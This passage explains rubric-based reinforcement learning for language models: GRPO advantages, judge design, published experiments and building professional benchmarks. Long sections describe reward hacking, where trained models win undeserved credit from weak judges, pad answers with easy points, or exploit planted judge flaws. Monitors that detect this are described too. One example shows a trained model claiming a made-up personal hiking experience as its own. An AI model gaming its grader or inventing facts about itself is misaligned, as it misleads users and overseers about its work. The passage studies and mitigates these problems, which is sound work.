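A developer can also use rubric scores to train the model that wrote the answers. Shan and Shao list 19 methods of training with rubrics, and the most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The "policy" is the model being trained, and "group relative" means GRPO rates each answer against other answers the model gave to the same prompt.

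### One update on the contract question

Suppose the model answers the contract question four times. The first answer gives $960,000 but mentions neither the notice nor the assumption about payment, and scores 0.64. The second and third give $480,000, mention both, and score 0.04 each. The fourth meets C1 to C4 without any penalty and scores 1.00.

GRPO turns each score into an advantage, using a formula that Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, set out:

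advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.43. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean, is 0.41.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.39 |

Training then makes every token of answers 1 and 4 more likely and every token of answers 2 and 3 less likely, in proportion to the advantage. To keep a single update from changing the model too much, Bansal and colleagues' training objective gives no further gain once a token's probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%, and it penalizes differences from a frozen copy of the starting model.

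GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, regardless of which part of the answer earned the score. Answers 2 and 3 rightly advise written notice, but training makes that advice less likely along with the wrong figure. As a rough measure of the effect, the advantages of the answers that give $960,000 add up to 1.90, while those of the answers that mention the notice add up to −0.51. This update therefore teaches the model about the amendment but makes it slightly less likely to mention the notice. Over many groups the problem should mostly even out, because mentioning the notice adds 0.24 to the score of any answer.

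*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) tries to use the rubric to assign credit more precisely. It sorts the criteria by the capability each one tests and tries to preserve gains in each capability during training. After training, scores on science questions were up to 7.43 points higher than the starting model's.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. Suppose the model has improved, and three of its answers now miss only C4, the assumption about payment, and score 0.88, while the fourth scores 1.00. The standard deviation is only 0.05, so the fourth answer has an advantage of 1.73, more than the perfect answer had in the first group. If the judge was wrong about C4, this large advantage comes from a grading mistake, and the model learns from it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues,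 2026) uses a related algorithm without the division, which would make this advantage 0.09.

### A sum of marks or one overall mark

The scores above come from marking each criterion separately and adding up the points. A developer could instead show the judge the answer and the whole rubric and ask for one mark from 1 to 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* tried both and got its best results overall from the single mark. This method also requires fewer marks. With 16 answers to each prompt, as in that study, the contract rubric would need 16 marks instead of 96.

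A judge that sees all the criteria at once can allow for overlap between those such as C1, C2 and C5, which all depend on finding the amendment. But an overall mark doesn't show which criteria the answer failed, which makes it harder to find out what the training is rewarding. The weights may matter less than rubric authors expect. When the researchers removed the labels that showed the judge which criteria were essential, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels.

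In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) used a much stricter rule to train a model to follow complex instructions, giving an answer a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The trained model met every criterion on 58.1% of test prompts, averaged over three categories, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. The paper gives 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's category scores average 52.8%, so one of the reported figures must be wrong. The test also used the all-or-nothing rule, which favored the model trained with it.

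On the contract question, this rule would turn the four scores into 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first answer, which has the right exposure, would get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two answers that give $480,000. The rule also becomes harsher as rubrics get longer. A model that meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, meets all of 7 criteria 48% of the time but all of 19 only 14% of the time. AdvancedIF rubrics average between six and ten criteria, depending on the category. The vendor Surge AI writes longer rubrics, with a median of 19 criteria, and its researchers give partial credit. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, start from the share of required criteria an answer meets and score bonus and penalty criteria separately.

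Weng and colleagues use a reward that averages a rubric score with an overall mark that the judge gives without seeing the rubric. If the prompt has exact requirements, such as a word limit, a program checks those and its result also counts towards the reward. The overall mark would help with the six-page memo that meets every criterion but doesn't give the exposure until page five. If the memo scores 1.00 on the rubric and 4 out of 10 overall, its reward is 0.70, while a short answer with the same rubric score and 9 out of 10 overall gets 0.95. Four models trained this way improved by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points on five tests of writing and instruction following. A language model wrote all the rubrics, so the result is weak evidence about the value of experts.

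Another weakness of adding up points is that very different answers can get the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. An answer to the contract question that meets C1, C2 and C3 but cites an invented clause scores 17 out of 25. So does an answer that applies the amendment, advises notice and states the assumption, but gives $1.2 million as the exposure. Yazdani and colleagues borrow a method from educational testing that assumes the marks all reflect one underlying quality. It estimates how hard each criterion is and how well that criterion separates good answers from bad ones. The assumption of a single quality is doubtful here, since a model can be good at finding amendments and bad at remembering deadlines.

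### Results of the main experiments

The table shows the main result of five experiments. The scores are not comparable between rows, because the tests differ.

| Study | Model trained | Training data | Test | Comparison | With rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Qwen2.5-7B | About 3,500 HealthBench prompts | 1,000 other HealthBench prompts | 23.9% (overall marks without a rubric) | 34.8% (physicians' rubrics) |
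| He and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | Prompts written by Surge's workers | AdvancedIF | 51.4% (before training) | 58.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | More than 5,000 examples | Average of seven tests | 65.3 (before training) | 70.5 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 79,000 search questions | Answer found in the top three results | 71.9% (no training) | 74.0% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Qwen3-4B | About 320 prompts from AdvancedIF | 81 other prompts from AdvancedIF | 75.6% (before training) | 79.5% |

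The rubric accounts for only part of the large gain in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The model scored 31.7% when the judge gave each answer an overall mark by comparing it with a reference answer. Turning the reference answers into rubrics raised this to 35.9%. About two-thirds of the improvement over 23.9% therefore came from showing the judge a good answer, and a third from the list of criteria. GPT-4o mini both supplied the reward and graded the main tests, so some of the gain may be specific to how it grades.

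Surge's experts wrote the training prompts for the Meta experiment. They wrote thousands of rubrics for other prompts, which Meta used to train a model to write rubrics for the training prompts. They also marked answers criterion by criterion, and Meta trained the judge on those marks, raising its F1 score against human marks from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Training a judge may be a good use of expert time, because one judge can grade answers to any number of prompts.

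Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard wanted to get as much as possible from very little expert time. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into a rubric of four weighted criteria. The reward combined the rubric score with a measure of how well the search worked.

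The paper also reports how often a group of eight rewrites of a user's question provided a training signal, which requires their scores to differ. With a pass-or-fail reward for finding the answer, only 6.5% of groups did. A finer measure of search quality raised this to 41.4%, and adding the experts' rubric raised it to about 44%. But the model trained with the finer measure alone did no better than searching with the original question (71.9% in both cases). Only the versions trained with the rubric did better, so more varied scores weren't enough to improve the results.

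The advertised improvement of "up to 6%" compares the rubric reward with pass-or-fail training, which made the model worse than no training. The gain over the original question is 2.1 percentage points. The paper is also about expert fields such as finance, but its data consists of general-knowledge questions.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran the smallest experiment, using 402 prompts with expert rubrics from AdvancedIF. They trained on 80% of the prompts and kept the rest for validation. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The later updates seem to have made the model worse even on prompts it had already trained on, unlike ordinary overfitting, where the training score keeps rising as the model memorizes its data. A developer should therefore save copies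 of the model throughout a run and keep the best one.

Rao and Callison-Burch used rubric scores as the training reward, but they picked the best of ten copies of the model using the same 81 validation prompts on which they report results, which inflates the improvement. When they generated new answers and had a different judge grade them, the improvement fell from 0.039 to 0.023, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

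### One or two thousand expert tasks

Data vendors have published the most striking results for small expert datasets. Mehta and colleagues at Surge trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts, mostly about business writing, scheduling and other office work. On prompts kept out of training, the share of rubric criteria it met rose by 15.5 percentage points, to within half a point of a model about 60 times its size that had not received this training.

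Mercor has published similar experiments in which models do long professional tasks in simulated workplaces. In January, Mercor (2026) described working with the AI company Applied Compute to train GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model with 355 billion parameters, on 874 expert tasks. The model was trained on each task once, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Before training, it fully solved 3.8% of the tasks in Mercor's APEX-Agents test on a single attempt. According to Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), its score nearly doubled. If that refers to the 3.8%, the trained model still failed to fully solve more than 90% of the tasks.

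In February, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported on a successor trained on almost 2,000 tasks. GLM 4.7, the starting model, ranked 17th on APEX-Agents before this training and fourth after it. The trained model came first in corporate law, where it fully solved 26.6% of tasks. Mercor reported even stronger improvements from its September experiment, which used a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B.

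Both vendors sell the kind of data they tested, and both built the tests on which they report the largest gains. Mercor reserved whole simulated workplaces for validation, but its idea of good work still shaped both the training tasks and the test. The results are good evidence that about a thousand expert tasks can improve a model's performance on closely related work, but weaker evidence that a customer with its own standards would see the same gain.

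### What model developers disclose

The Meta paper names the vendor and describes how the training used experts' rubrics and marks, which is unusually open for a large developer. But it covers a research project on an existing model, and doesn't report how much of the method Meta uses in its products.

Developers of newer models have said less about experts. Weng and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale post-training now uses rubrics, model-generated judgments and program checks as rewards. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 doesn't mention rubrics. The best source on OpenAI and Anthropic is reporting by The Information. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Palazzolo writes that both companies have "doubled down" on training models in copies of real apps and on having experts teach them new things.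 Rubrics are clearly in wide use, but outsiders can't tell how much of a leading model's ability comes from them.

### How behavior changes

Rubric rewards seem to improve format and style first. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unsolved. One would expect this from a few hundred prompts, because a model can quickly learn to check its answer against a list of instructions, but the reward can't teach it facts it doesn't know.

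Answers also become more complete, at least by the rubric's definition. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model trained on all the criteria scored 37.2% on HealthBench, compared with 34.9% for one trained only on the essential criteria. More complete answers aren't necessarily longer. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, the average validation answer shrank from 1,097 tokens to 733 while its score rose. However, prompts in AdvancedIF often ask for a particular length or structure, whereas rubrics like HealthBench's, which favor thorough answers, would probably make answers longer.

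Training on rubric scores can greatly change a model's tone. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a model for the Chinese company Ant Group with more than 10,000 rubrics, many of them about writing and empathy. They wanted plain, human-sounding answers without the preachy tone of many chatbots. In one of their examples, a user asks, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model explains that it has no personal experiences and asks about the user's, while the trained model describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps as its own experience.

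Huang and colleagues present this as an improvement in style, but the model now invents a life story for itself. The style rubric they print rewards an authentic voice and concrete details, and doesn't penalize false claims the model makes about itself. The answer also isn't very plain, since it calls the hiker's body "a symphony of ache".

Training on one kind of rubric can also make a model worse at skills that other rubrics reward. When Huang and colleagues used only rubrics for creativity and empathy, the model's scores on two tests of following instructions fell by about 6 points. When they used only rubrics for following instructions, its score for emotional intelligence fell by 2.2. They call this the "seesaw effect" and reduced it by training in two stages, with instructions first and creative work second. A vendor that supplies legal rubrics can't assume they will have the same effect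 when the developer combines them with other rubrics as they do alone.

There is less evidence about caution. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing every criterion about mistakes to avoid left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that the language model that wrote those criteria was bad at predicting which mistakes would matter. If so, an expert who has watched the model fail could contribute more to this part of the rubric. For example, the author wrote C5 after seeing the model give the figure $480,000.

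### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Several studies tested their models on tasks that were not part of the training. In the table, MultiChallenge tests how models handle long conversations, and IFEval tests whether they follow simple instructions in ways a program can check. The tests run after training on CoreCraft, Surge's simulated company, cover the use of software tools.

| Training | Test outside the training data | Change in points |
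|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | MultiChallenge | +2.9 |
| | IFEval | +0.1 |
| Mehta and colleagues, 1,000 prompts | MultiChallenge | +10.1 |
| | AdvancedIF | +8.4 |
| Mehta and colleagues, CoreCraft | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | +4.5 |
| | τ²-Bench | +7.4 |
| | Toolathlon | +6.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.3 |
| | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | −2.7 |
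| | LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.3 |

Most of the changes are positive, and the largest gains are on tasks that resemble the training. Some of the tests are not fully independent, however. Surge's workers wrote the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF, so Surge's gain of 8.4 points on that test partly reflects agreement among its own experts. Surge's gain of 10.1 points on MultiChallenge is more convincing because the test comes from a competitor, Scale AI. That gain was also much larger than Meta's on the same test, perhaps because a small model has more room to improve than Llama 4 Maverick.

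Mercor checked whether the training also improved results on other benchmarks. In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) tested the February model on Toolathlon, OpenAI's GDPval and APEX, another Mercor test, which covers professional reasoning without the simulated workplace. All three scores improved, APEX by 5.7 points.

The table shows losses on science and programming, although Huang and colleagues write that their model kept its general abilities. Their claim is true of the averages, but the reasoning average fell by only 0.4 points partly because it includes a gain of 4.2 points on AIME 2024. That mathematics competition has 30 problems, so 4.2 points is little more than one problem. The drop of 4.3 points in programming would worry a developer whose customers mostly write code.

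### The same expert answers as text to imitate

*Rubrics as Rewards* also compared rubric rewards with supervised fine-tuning. A model trained to imitate expert answers to HealthBench prompts scored 20.4%, compared with 34.8% for one trained with rewards based on physicians' rubrics. Imitation scored lower than training on overall marks from a judge given no reference answer or rubric, which reached 23.9% without any expert material.

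The comparison is slightly biased against imitation, because the test used the same kind of rubric as the reward. Physicians' own answers also score poorly on HealthBench, so a model that copied them perfectly would too. But on the contract question, GRPO does two things that imitation doesn't. It lets the model keep its own wording, since any answer that meets all the criteria scores 1.00, and it makes $480,000 less likely whenever the model gives that figure in a low-scoring answer.

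But GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already gives, so a model that never finds Amendment 2 may first need fine-tuning on a few golden outputs. This step isn't always necessary. Mercor's January experiment did without it, even though the model initially solved only 3.8% of the tasks.

A golden output can also be more useful as a reference for the judge than as a training example for the model. Training that compared the model's attempts with reference answers led to a score of 31.7%, while training directly on expert answers led to 20.4%. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley extended this idea by giving the judge background material that the model being trained never saw. They derived their rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents.

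## When scores rise and the work does not improve

A model trained on rubric scores can score higher without getting better at the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the scores were accurate.

Suppose that after some training the model gives this answer to the contract question:

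> Amendment 2 doubles the cap for data breaches, so your maximum exposure is $960,000, assuming your customer paid every fee. I suggest telling the customer about the breach promptly and accepting responsibility for it.

Telling the customer "promptly" doesn't meet C3, which requires written notice within five business days. An inaccurate judge model might give the 6 points anyway, raising the score from 0.76 to 1.00. A better judge would avoid this error. The advice to accept responsibility could do the client more harm, because an admission of fault may weaken its position in a dispute. But the rubric has no criterion on admissions, so even a perfect judge would give the answer 0.76 with or without that advice.

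### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, gives the most detailed evidence on both problems. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

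Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They calculated the point-weighted share of these that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

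By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the new credit. The true share of undeserved credit may be higher, because the researchers didn't count a case if any panel judge accepted it. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

The panel is also made up of models, so the researchers compared its grades with experts' marks on a separate set of answers. Its members had macro F1 scores between 79.4% and 81.3%, and the strong training judge did about as well. GPT-4o mini scored only about 4 to 6 points lower than the strong judge on this grading test, but the difference had large effects in training.

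Training with the weak judge still improved the medical model, but less than training with the strong judge did, and the later steps reversed part of the improvement. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score, as graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

### Three recurring judge errors

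Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples here apply those groups to the contract rubric.

| Judge error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | Credits C3 for advice to send written notice, without a deadline |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Credits C2 when the answer says that Amendment 2 doubles $480,000 but never gives the result |
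| Accepts related content in place of the exact point | 29.4% | Credits C4 for advice to keep records of fee payments |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The model was writing more answers of the kinds that judges already misjudged, rather than finding new kinds of loophole.

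Better wording could prevent some of these errors. For example, C3 could state that an answer fails it if either the written form or the deadline is missing.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

The second finding is more troubling for rubric writers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they rated the answers without it.

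The ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because 90.2% of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer can earn more of the points for content, but it also makes more claims that could be wrong. The researchers note that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't retrain the model with different rubrics.

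The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either, because they had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medicine, but they favored the original model's shorter answers. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of harm than the judges' overall preference.

### Would expert rubrics have the same gaps?

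The rubrics in these training runs came from RubricHub, a large collection that language models generated. Some are much worse than what a competent expert would write. In one example, a user asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. One of the rubric's 16 criteria requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and another requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, even though others reward a brief answer.

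Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the trained medical model on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the points concern things to avoid. The pattern was the same but weaker. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, accuracy fell by 0.42 and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The model had still trained on RubricHub's rubrics, so this doesn't show the effect of training on physicians' rubrics.

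Expert rubrics probably have smaller gaps. In the contract rubric, for example, penalties account for 13 of the 38 points, or 34%. But no expert can list every piece of bad advice in advance. Most of the successful results in the previous section are also rubric scores, which don't measure what the rubrics leave out.

Having an expert write the criteria doesn't prevent judge errors either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed that plants a known flaw in the judge by adding a bonus to the rubric score whenever an answer contains a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on HealthBench prompts without the bonus improved from 42.8% to 47.4%. With a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1%, even though physicians' rubrics still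 supplied the rest of the reward.

### Which flaws a model finds first

In CHERRL, the model exploited the planted flaw in six of eight settings, but the timing varied widely. It began to exploit a bonus for blessing phrases on HealthBench at about step 68, but did not exploit a bonus for self-praise until step 460. The researchers found that a model exploits a feature sooner if good answers already tend to contain it. Ordinary training makes such a feature more common, so the model has more chances to earn the bonus.

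*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a simple way to predict which flaw a model will exploit first in a judge that checks mathematics answers. It multiplies how often the model produces each kind of flawed answer by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, it exploited the one with the highest product first. Suppose the model gives vague advice about notice in 30% of its answers to the contract question, and the judge wrongly credits that advice 20% of the time. Then 6% of answers get undeserved credit for it. If the model praises itself in only one answer out of 200, self-praise earns undeserved credit in less than 0.5% of answers, even if the judge rewards it 90% of the time. A developer with limited time should first fix how the judge grades vague advice about notice.

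Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts. On these prompts, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to get a reward, so it has a large advantage. This is a concern for prompts written to expose failures, although partial credit from a rubric should reduce it somewhat.

### Improving the judge

A stronger judge is the remedy with the clearest evidence for reducing undeserved credit. It also reduced some of the damage caused by gaps in the rubrics. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 with the weak one. But a stronger judge can cost far more per mark, and training requires a huge number of marks.

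For some criteria, a program can do part of the judging. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, does this for questions about images. A language model extracts a value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model isn't shown the correct value, which it might copy instead of reading the answer. For C2, the language model would extract the maximum exposure and the program would check that it equals $960,000.

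The researchers tested the judge on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. Of those that never stated a final answer, it gave undeserved credit to 11.5% with the program and 15.1% without it. For answers designed to fool it, the figures were 18.0% and 21.2%. Its accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% either way, so testing it only on those would not have shown the difference.

These reductions are modest. Models trained with the full method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 tests than models trained only on whether the final answer was right, but the researchers changed several things at once. A judge model still has to assess every criterion that a program can't check.

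### Penalties, gates and grouped criteria

One way to fill a gap in a rubric is to add a penalty. When He and colleagues at Meta trained a model to follow instructions, it began adding long evaluations of its own answers, which earned undeserved credit from the judge, so they added criteria against such tricks. In the contract rubric, the author could deduct 8 points for advising the client to admit fault, but an answer could earn those points back elsewhere. A gate that fails any answer giving that advice would prevent this, but grading mistakes would then do more harm.

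*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes an intermediate method, ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one phase of the task. The answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the contract rubric, C1, C2 and C5 could form one group about the exposure, and C3, C4 and C6 another about the advice. The second group's named failure could be advising the client to admit fault. The answer at the start of this section would earn only the exposure group's 24 of 38 points, or 0.63, even if the judge wrongly credited C3.

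The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench using two scores. Coverage is based on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is based on the shared criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
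| Adding up separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same method, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training a model on the sum of its points for separate criteria raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the shared criteria for that case. Limiting the length of answers didn't solve the problem, because a shorter answer can still be filled with easy points. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

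ProRubric did no better on these scores than asking the judge for one overall mark, which doesn't require reorganizing any rubrics. Removing the named failures lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference that could be due to chance. All these models remained far below the original model's 54.1. Supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers reached 66.3, so imitation may be safer when good example answers exist and the rubrics are poor.

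Adding up points reduced appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing. The researchers couldn't explain why.

They also found an easy way to check a reward before training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it. A lawyer can run the same check on a golden output. Deleting the exposure from the contract answer should lower the score a lot, and adding a paragraph about insurance should not raise it.

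### Dropping or rewriting criteria during training

Another approach is to randomly leave out some of the criteria at each training step, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did in *Rubric Dropout*. They left out the same criteria for every answer to a given prompt. A model that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary then earns points for it only some of the time. Dropout rates of 30% to 50% worked best, and 60% did slightly worse than no dropout.

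They trained models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to test prompts every 20 steps. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| | Best score, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a better model than training with dropout did, on average, late in the run.

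The smaller gains are also uncertain, because the researchers ran most settings only once. They ran 50% dropout twice with a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so the second run showed no benefit. The gains in science are larger and more convincing.

Dropout makes more sense for RubricHub's medical rubrics, which average about 30 criteria, than for short expert ones. If training dropped three of the six contract criteria at random, one in 20 selections would remove C1, C2 and C5 together, and the exposure would have no effect on the score. A rubric's author could exempt the essential criteria from dropout, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

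Developers can also revise the criteria as the model changes. *DR Tulu*, a project to train research assistants, keeps generating rules against the tricks it detects, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's highest-scoring answer at each step with a good answer GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the model seems to be exploiting a criterion, a judge rewrites that criterion or adds a rule that sets the score to zero. Otherwise the judge looks for a real difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a new or sharper criterion.

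Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they tested, only theirs kept improving its win rate against GPT-4.1's answers throughout 300 steps. For a stumper, the expert's golden output could replace GPT-4.1's answer. It would give the judge an example of proper advice about notice, but it might not reveal that accepting responsibility is a mistake.

Automatic revision is also risky because the judge that rewrites the criteria may misinterpret the task. *AMARIS* (2026) limits this risk by keeping one set of criteria fixed and revising only a second set. An expert's essential criteria belong in the fixed set. The developer also needs an unchanged rubric for testing, because scores from before and after a revision aren't comparable.

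### Warning signs and when to stop

The training score is a poor guide to when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. It is better to have a stronger judge grade each saved copy of the model on prompts kept out of training. In the medical run without dropout, the score Claude gave peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o mini gave kept rising to 72%.

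Some signs of this problem are visible in the answers. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A developer should read a sample of answers whenever length and score rise together, though longer answers aren't always worse.

An AI agent can also search the training records for such changes. Wang and colleagues built one that compares early and late answers, guesses what trick the model has learned and estimates when it began. It has access to the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but not the planted bonus. The better version detected hacking in all six CHERRL runs where it occurred, and its estimates of when it began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed three. Each run had only one planted flaw, and the comparison doesn't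 measure false alarms because it included no runs without hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and then calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [ln p(token | prompt) − ln p(token | prompt and rubric)]

If a typical token has a 60% probability with the rubric and 45% without it, the gap is ln 0.45 − ln 0.60, or −0.29. The gap moves toward zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's score stopped rising. In the medical runs, choosing the copy with the smallest gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, while choosing by the training score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. But the gap can't be used to find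 what the rubric omits, because it measures progress toward the rubric.

Only a comparison without the rubric can show whether the work has improved. It should start early, because in the ProRubric study, scoring answers by adding up points cut appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 training steps. Models are unreliable graders for this comparison. When two models compared science answers without a rubric in the same study, one chose the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

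Lawyers could instead compare 50 pairs of answers from the original and trained models without knowing which model wrote which. At JudgmentBench's typical speed, this would take about 96 minutes. If the lawyers had no preference, they would choose the original model's answer in 32 or more pairs only about 3% of the time. Graders often favor longer answers, so a preference for the original model's answers would be a particularly strong warning if those answers were shorter.

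A reasonable rule is to stop training when the stronger judge's score hasn't risen for several checks in a row, or as soon as the lawyers clearly prefer the original. The developer then goes back to the best saved copy. If the stronger judge rejects much of what the training judge credits, the developer should replace the training judge or tighten the wording of the criteria. If both judges score the answers highly but the lawyers don't approve of them, the lawyers' reasons are the best source of new criteria.

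## Building tests of professional work from expert data

The same prompts, golden outputs and rubrics can also become a public test, or benchmark, of how well models do professional work.

The makers of a test first choose the occupations and tasks. Experts then gather or invent the files that each task needs. Most tasks need files or software: in *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had a language model sort 2,058 core tasks from business, computing and management jobs, and only 149 (7%) suited a text-only exam. Next, the experts write either a finished piece of work to compare with the model's or a list of criteria for grading it. The makers usually keep some tasks private. They also fix the judge, the number of attempts and the scoring formula, because changing the judge alone can move a score by several points. Then they publish the results, often with some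 of the tasks.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built a test that covers 44 occupations. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Among the occupations in each sector that people do mostly on a computer, it picked about five with the highest total pay. The list includes lawyers, nurses and film editors. People in all 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

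The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They based each request on work they had done, attached any files it needed, and supplied the finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. At least three people reviewed every task. The full test has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220, five for each occupation. A typical published task takes a professional nearly seven hours.

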